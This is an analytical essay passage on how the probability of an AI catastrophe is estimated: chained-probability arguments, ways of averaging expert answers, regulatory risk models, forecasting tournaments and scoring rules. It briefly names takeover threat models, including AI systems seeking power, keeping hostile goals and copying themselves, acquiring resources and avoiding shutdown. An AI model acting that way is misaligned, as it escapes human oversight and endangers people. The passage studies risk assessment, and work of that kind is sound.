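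A chain also leaves out every other route to the same catastrophe. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might escape before anyone decided to deploy it. Carlsmith therefore called his product a lower bound, though, like Hellman's for nuclear war, it could still be too high. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for the omitted routes.

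*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects more fundamentally that the chain describes how to avoid a catastrophe, when people should ask how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Changing the question can reverse the conclusion. If safety requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

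Listing many routes to a catastrophe can exaggerate its probability, just as splitting a route into many steps can understate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people who slightly overestimate the probability of each of many routes will get a large total when they add them up. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

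Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "ridiculous", and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He wrote that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of only one plausible route to revival. He also wrote that businesses routinely predict how many customers they will gain by multiplying the rates at which people pass each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can usually count how many people pass each stage, and nobody can do that for an AI takeover. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that people who refuse to split up a claim may not notice how many things it needs to be true.

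*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a survey by the health economist Bates, gives some idea of how large the bias is. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums about six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents advanced AI and setting no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying lowered the estimate only slightly, but respondents may have adjusted their direct answers to fit the six they had just given.

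### Averaging uncertain steps

Bates's main argument was that 18.7% is misleading because the respondents disagreed so widely about each step. To account for this, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's best estimate, an average of all 5,000, was 1.6%.

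A low estimate for one step lowers the product more than a high estimate can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Most products are therefore close to zero, and a few are very high.

This bunching does not lower the ordinary average. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for an average of 50%. Two such steps, drawn independently, give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The ordinary average of these products is 25%, which is 50% of 50%, but their geometric mean is 9%. Bates's 1.6% is low partly because it is based on the geometric mean of the odds.

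The table shows how much the choice of average changes the result when there are only two estimates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

| What is averaged | 1% and 90% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 45.5% | 5.1% |
| Odds | 81.8% | 5.3% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities (geometric mean) | 9.5% | 1.0% |
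| Logarithms of the odds (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% | 1.0% |

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can give results that do not add up to 100%. For estimates of 1% and 90%, it gives a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe and a 31.5% chance of none. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this problem. It also gives weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which an ordinary average almost ignores. This is a reason to use it when combining several forecasters' opinions.

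But when the estimates describe rival possibilities and one of them is true, the ordinary average is the right one, as it was for rival reference classes. If an insurer covered a thousand planets, half with a 1% risk of an AI takeover and half with a 90% risk, about 455 planets would be taken over. Premiums based on a 23.2% risk for each planet would soon bankrupt the insurer.

Bates's random draws also combine different people's answers to the six steps, which removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about every step. When a reader pointed this out, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead. The table compares the results of the two methods.

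| How the six answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Taken from the same person | 2.3% | 17% |

Someone who thinks one of the 42 respondents is right, but has no idea which, should therefore put the probability at 17%. Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the type of average used, and the rest comes from mixing different people's answers.

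Bates cared more about the spread than the single figure. The essay usefully points out that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is very valuable to find out which, because the two cases call for different policies. But the spread measures how much 42 people disagree. Turning it into a 50% chance that "we live in a low-risk world" assumes that the real possibilities vary in the same way as those people's answers.

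### Models for developers and regulators

Recent proposals try to replace some of these opinions with measurements. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as describing the path from a source of danger to the harm and estimating how likely and how severe each part of that path is. They complain that AI developers mostly publish their models' scores on capability tests, which are only an input to this work. A regulator cannot tell from a high score on a hacking test how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do.

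Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, one attack will succeed every five years. If an AI system raises each group's chance to 3%, the average rises to three every five years. Researchers can measure part of this increase by giving some teams access to the AI system and others none. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but that result applies only to the models of the time. The number of real groups attempting such attacks has to be estimated from incomplete records or by experts.

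Touzet and her co-authors looked at five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements that a design must meet regardless of the estimates. They want the same for AI. Under their proposal, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They concede that fixed guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The limits would also be hard to apply, since a regulator with a 10% limit could not tell whether a risk estimated at between 1% and 40% was acceptable.

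Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts compared two ways of building such models. One is to start from particular scenarios and estimate the probability of each step. The other is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which. A network could include the difficulty of controlling AI systems as one factor with arrows to several steps, which would avoid the error that turned 27% into 5% in the earlier example. But networks can require many inputs. A step that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs up to 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and a step that depends on ten needs up to 1,024. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for such networks. They also describe an adaptation of engineering methods in which assessors give only broad bands of risk and must write down their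 assumptions.

Like fault trees, these models leave out any disaster that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and his co-authors propose that one team should write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters, working independently, should then estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The total loss over a period is the sum

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of catastrophes, which is random, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined, where it can at least receive a number.

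Their precedent is a US government programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers can estimate these losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover, and they don't have to estimate how likely the attack is. For AI, the underwriters would have to estimate that probability too, with no claims history to guide them. A scenario detailed enough to help them estimate losses has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so they have to price the whole group of attacks it represents. Deciding what belongs in that group is the reference class problem again.

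### "Probability" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already depends on such estimates, because it sets stricter rules for riskier systems and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the EU has not set a method for calculating risk, and that the result depends on what counts as the event. If one conversation in ten million causes harm, the probability per conversation is negligible, but a system that holds 50 million conversations a year has a 99.3% chance of at least one harmful conversation a year.

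The choice of statistical method also affects companies' incentives. A company that uses the observed frequency can report a probability of zero for any harm it has not yet recorded, so it has a reason to collect as little data as possible. Gasiola and his co-authors call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". A regulator could reverse the incentive by asking for an upper confidence limit instead. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without harm would then count as a risk of up to 3%, and a million as a risk of up to 0.0003%. The paper recommends asking for estimates under several interpretations, because none suits every case.

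Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. It bans some practices outright, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely the harm is. Multiplying probability by severity could put an extreme but improbable harm in the lowest category, whereas a regulator who starts with severity would examine it anyway. This approach suits an AI takeover, whose severity is much clearer than its probability. But the regulator would still need some test of plausibility, because people can imagine a path to disaster from almost any capable system.

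### Which steps have data

The steps towards an AI catastrophe differ greatly in how much anyone can measure.

| Step | What researchers can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough | Test scores and how fast they rise | Whether the scores carry over to real tasks |
| Companies build and deploy them | Investment, sales and use | Whether caution or regulation will slow them |
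| People try to misuse them | Detected attempts, and experiments with and without AI help | Undetected attempts, and what future models will add |
| A system seeks power | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour when a real opportunity arises |
| It keeps a hostile goal over months of real use | Nothing yet | Everything |
| Every defence against it fails | How single defences perform in tests | Whether they would all fail together |

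Testing defences one at a time does little to narrow down the probability that they all fail. If four defences each fail against a hostile system one time in ten, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the same cause always makes them fail together.

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on the steps without data. If we were certain that the systems will be possible and that companies will want them, his original 5.1% would rise only to 9.9%. With both of those steps granted and his 95% kept for the last, the total would range from 0.8% to 49% as the chance of each of the three steps in between (unsafe systems being easier to build, their doing great damage, and people failing to stop them) rises from 20% to 80%.

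## Can forecasters' probabilities of catastrophe be checked?

Carlsmith's numbers were one person's judgement. Other researchers have asked many people for theirs, chosen people with good forecasting records, and offered money for accuracy. This works well for elections, because everyone soon learns who won. Nobody will know until 2100 whether a catastrophe happens by then, so researchers need other ways to judge the forecasts.

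### What forecasters have predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). Superforecasters have excellent records on questions usually settled within two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100: 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below about 5,000.

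The groups were furthest apart on AI. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Forecasters hardly changed their minds during four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

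The institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel about an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

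In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading AI models make the forecasts. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The published figure is the median of the four. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from 10 September.

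| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | – | – | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | – | – | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow scenario | AI catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid scenario | AI catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
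| AIRO models, 2026 | AI catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. All the outcomes in the table are defined by deaths, so a takeover that left most people alive would not count. AIRO has a separate question about humanity losing power.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade corresponds to a constant hazard rate of at least 1.05% a year. That is much higher than the rates implied by the other forecasts, even though extinction is the most extreme outcome considered. The AIRO models' 6% by 2050 and the LEAP experts' 2%, both for a less extreme outcome, imply about 0.25% and 0.08% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 implies about 0.005% a year. A decade without extinction would hardly test Hubinger's figure, since such a decade would be only about 1.1 times as likely if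 the risk were almost zero as if it were 10%.

Gold worried that journalists and the public would take "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert estimate. He contrasted it with forecasts during the Covid pandemic, when epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. He objected only to numbers without evidence, not to warnings about AI.

Some people who give such numbers agree that they are weak. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20% and added that anyone giving such estimates "is really just making a wild guess". It also cites estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. These figures do not all describe the same outcome, and even one person's estimate can change meaning as others repeat it.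 Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the AIRO announcement reports his estimate as a 25% chance of extinction.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

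| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains all four results. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1. If the four tests were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

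Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

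The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-run risks.

This is weak evidence that no such link exists. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 questions also depends heavily on luck, which makes any real link look weaker. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as 0.15. Still, the result means that nobody can use these scores to dismiss either side.

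More answers to similar questions may not help much. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, we cannot use those events to tell which side is right about 2100.

The surprises about AI progress are more relevant, but only to part of the disagreement. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose about fourfold, to 1%, which is still below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what such systems would do, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

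### How scoring rules treat small probabilities

A scoring rule grades probability forecasts once outcomes are known. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The table shows both as penalties, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
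|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The Brier score gives forecasts of 1% and 0.1% nearly the same penalty, whether or not the event happens. The difference between those forecasts can matter, because a 1% chance of a major hurricane may justify preparations that a 0.1% chance would not. If the event happens, the logarithmic score gives the 0.1% forecast a clearly larger penalty, which is why *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers it better suited to rare disasters. But if the event does not happen, the two logarithmic penalties differ by only 0.009.

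Averaging scores over many questions can hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% for the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but is somewhat better than chance on the others, and scores about 0.1. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although the first would be far more useful for avoiding disasters.

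Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens suffers an infinite logarithmic penalty. They argue that an uncertain forecaster should therefore report the higher end of their range, and add in a note that, more exactly, the forecaster should report the mean. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. That is within a factor of two of the top of the range, but it is also the figure that the laws of probability require for a single event.

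The mean of a range of probabilities does not show how wide the range is. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, note that ordinary proper scoring rules are inadequate for eliciting truthful forecasts when a forecaster's belief is a range of probabilities. In their scheme, decision makers first say how they will use the range, for example by averaging it or by taking the worst case.

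### Could a track record reveal exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record could not reveal that a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule.

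The result depends on the easily missed assumption that F and G answer different questions. The calculation for the logarithmic score shows how much the assumption matters.

1. F and G differ only when *p* is below ε. On such a question, F's expected lead is *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)], which is close to *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*.
2. Integrating this from 0 to ε gives F's average lead over all questions. The first term contributes −ε²/4 and the rest contributes ε²/2, so the lead is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question.
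3. If the questions differ, F may simply get harder ones or have worse luck. One forecaster's score on a random question has a variance of 1/4, so the difference between two forecasters' scores has a variance of 1/2. F's total lead after *N* questions has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which requires *N* = 1.645² × (1/2)/(ε²/4)², or about 2.2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is 1/ε⁴, without the constant factor.
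4. If the questions are the same, F and G get identical scores on 99% of them, and this luck cancels out. The variance of F's lead falls from 1/2 to about ε²/4. Now *N* = 1.645²/(ε²/4), or about 108,000.
5. If, in addition, every true probability is below 1%, F's lead per question and its variance are both about ε/4, and *N* falls to about 1,080.

The same steps work for the Brier score.

| Questions | Needed with the logarithmic score | Needed with the Brier score |
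|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same for both | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The exaggeration is detectable in principle. Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, so the lower rows are the relevant ones, although the figures in the last row are rough because only about five of the thousand events would happen.

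If G exaggerates as badly as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, giving 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, the error is even easier to detect. By the rule of three, if none of 300 such events occurs, we can reject 1% as their average probability.

In practice, mistakes in recording outcomes can ruin the test. If a question about a very unlikely event has a 1% chance of being wrongly recorded as "yes", the event will appear to happen at least 1% of the time, and G's floor will look like good judgement. For the questions in the thought experiment, G gets the better expected logarithmic score once the error rate exceeds about 0.25%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes.

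The events used to check a forecaster also have to be comparable to the catastrophe in question. Someone could judge the chances of earthquakes and bank failures perfectly and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that people with good records usually keep them, but their data come from geopolitical tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a successful election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which few people would believe. It is easy enough to collect a thousand resolved questions about unlikely events, but there aren't a thousand about events that resemble an AI takeover.

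### How people judge tiny probabilities

The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. When the institute asked the public to estimate the chance of extinction, the median was 5% in a version of the survey that asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million in a version that asked for odds and gave different examples of familiar risks. In the online discussion of the tournament's results, an employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, since they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

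Morris explains that people also treat tiny probabilities inconsistently, usually ignoring a very unlikely event but giving it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey about extinction could therefore raise the estimates it collects. In laboratory experiments with chances as low as 1 in 10,000 of losing everything, people mostly failed to distinguish one tiny probability from another. The institute has been testing a method borrowed from research on perception, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

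### Who answers the questions

About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading danger to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Selective participation can change even the median forecast. Suppose 20% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% and the other 80% put it at 1%. The median across all researchers is 1%. If the more worried researchers are three times as likely to take part, they make up 43% of the sample and the sample median is still 1%. If they are six times as likely, they make up 60% and the sample median becomes 10%.

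Narayanan and Kapoor expect selection to push estimates up, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophes may be more attracted to forecasting. They find the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk less persuasive. The tournament's record on AI progress suggests a bias in the opposite direction, since both groups underestimated that progress.

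Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from differing views of how fragile the world is in general, rather than from knowledge of AI.

### Scoring people without waiting for the outcome

The outcomes of the tournament's long-run questions might not be known until 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In theory, the best strategy is to work out the true answer, because the others will be trying to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts made this way were as good as conventionally scored ones in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid policies.

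They doubt the method works for AI. It assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, which is true only if there is evidence to find. It also assumes that people have no easier way to guess one another's answers, but the published medians now provide one. Two forecasters who both privately believe the probability is 5% might each write 0.4%, because each expects the other to stay close to the superforecasters' earlier median of 0.38%.

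In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That mistake does not show that their own forecasts of catastrophe were wrong, because predicting what others believe is different from judging whether those beliefs are correct.

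The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does use outcomes, and it is the best-known form of the weighted aggregation that Beard and his co-authors reviewed. Each expert first answers test questions in their field to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a lower bound, a middle value and an upper bound, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten will fall outside the range.

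The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If one true answer falls below the expert's range, one falls above it, and the rest split evenly above and below the expert's middle values, the score is about 0.83. A second expert with two answers outside on each side scores 0.10, and a third with three on each side scores 0.002. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. If all three give equally narrow ranges, the first expert gets about eight times as much weight as the second and over 400 times as much as the third.

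Cooke's method suits volcanology, where the organisers can base test questions on past eruptions. For an AI takeover, they would have to ask about something else, such as test scores or investment. Answers to ten questions about 5% tails also give very little evidence of whether an expert can tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

Language models may soon make such exercises much faster. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of language models in place of human experts and cut the time needed from months to minutes. In one comparison, the models' answers matched a human panel's more closely than two human panels' answers matched each other. But if human experts share a bias, a panel of models that imitates them well will have it too.

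### Does a good record make AI forecasters more trustworthy?

The case for AIRO rests mainly on the models' success with ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its own forecasting test, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Other contests have produced similar results to ForecastBench, though. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

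It is less clear whether this skill extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did much worse on these questions, and experts told Alexander that the models probably still trailed top superforecasters there. AIRO relies on conditional questions when it asks how faster AI progress would change the risk. To measure skill at answering them, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

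Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

A model that searches the web can find and copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to know whether a model has any forecasting ability of its own. For AIRO, agreement with human experts would therefore not count as independent confirmation. So far, the models' estimate of the risk by 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' figure.

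Unlike people, AI models could easily answer the 100,000 questions in the thought experiment. But checking their forecasts would still require known outcomes. The quickest way to get these is to ask models about past events as if they were in the future, which lets information about the outcomes leak in. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. If a model can infer that it is being tested in 2025, it can also infer that the answer is no, because the question must already be settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

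### What can be checked without an outcome

Defenders of these forecasts reply that critics also estimate risks, but in words rather than numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, a claim that compares two probabilities.

Stating probabilities as numbers makes it possible to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. These beliefs contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her total estimate. If she had described all three probabilities only as "very unlikely", the contradiction would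 not have been apparent.

Defenders also value forecasts that change as news arrives. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some newspaper commentators were still predicting no invasion.

Those forecasters could follow reports of troops gathering at the border, but the two sides of the AI debate have trouble finding early evidence that would settle their dispute. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and 11 who put it at about 0.1%, and asked which events by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics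 said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. On average, the two groups expected that learning the answer to even the best question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

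## Should deep uncertainty be given as one number, a range or no number?

After months of argument, some well-informed people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and others at 0.1%. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or probabilities. Many forecasters think everyone should still give a single number. Some statisticians and philosophers prefer a range, and some critics would give no number at all.

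### The case for one number

People who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their actions can imply one. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If it cares only about average costs and declines to pay, it is acting as if the probability were below 1%. Ramsey and de Finetti based their theories of probability on choices like this. One refusal to pay gives only an upper limit, and narrowing that to a single number takes many such choices.

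Numbers also expose disagreements that words hide. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes how military advisers in 1961 gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed. Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "very unlikely" could describe people reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, although reaching the galaxy would require new physics.

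Critics object that a precise figure suggests knowledge that nobody has. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. He would give a 50% probability of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

Alexander adds that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That number depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. An equally ignorant person who divided them into extinction, a takeover with survivors, and neither could just as well give each a third. Alexander's better point is that nobody is that ignorant, because we know that most technologies have not destroyed the world. That is a reason to start well below 50%.

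With numerical estimates, people can also find and correct their mistakes. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Nobody could have measured the overconfidence or the improvement if the officials had answered only "likely" or "unlikely".

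### Two people who say 5%

Two engineers each estimate a 5% chance that a pump will fail to start. One has seen 100 failures in 2,000 starts. Her colleague has no data on this pump and is guessing from experience with other machines. He gives his guess as much weight as one failure in 20 starts. They then watch 20 new starts, and each adds the results to the counts they began with.

| New evidence | Estimate based on 2,000 starts | Estimate based on a guess |
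|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| No failures in 20 starts | 4.95% | 2.5% |
| Five failures in 20 starts | 5.2% | 15% |

Before the test, both would accept the same bets on the next start. They would disagree about the next two, because a failure on the first would raise the colleague's estimated chance of failure on the second. She puts the chance of two failures in a row at 0.25%, and he puts it at 0.48%.

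Her estimate is more resilient, meaning that new evidence moves it less. Gregory Lewis recommends reporting resilience alongside the number in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). The colleague could say that his estimate is 5% but that 20 more starts would typically move it by about 3 percentage points. The same evidence would typically move hers by about 0.05 points.

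Lewis thinks it is better to give an unrounded estimate and say how much it might change than to round it. If an analyst rounds a 12% chance of famine to 10%, later calculations using that figure will understate the benefits of preventing the famine by a sixth. For an event with no repeated trials, Lewis suggests predicting how far another five hours of study would move the estimate, or where the median estimate of a group of superforecasters would lie. Forecasters can check these predictions without waiting for the event. But an estimate may also remain stable because the person who made it ignores new evidence.

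*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into three parts: how much a judgement rests on evidence about the case rather than on prior assumptions, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the judgement is likely to change with further study. The paper illustrates these with two decisions by American presidents.

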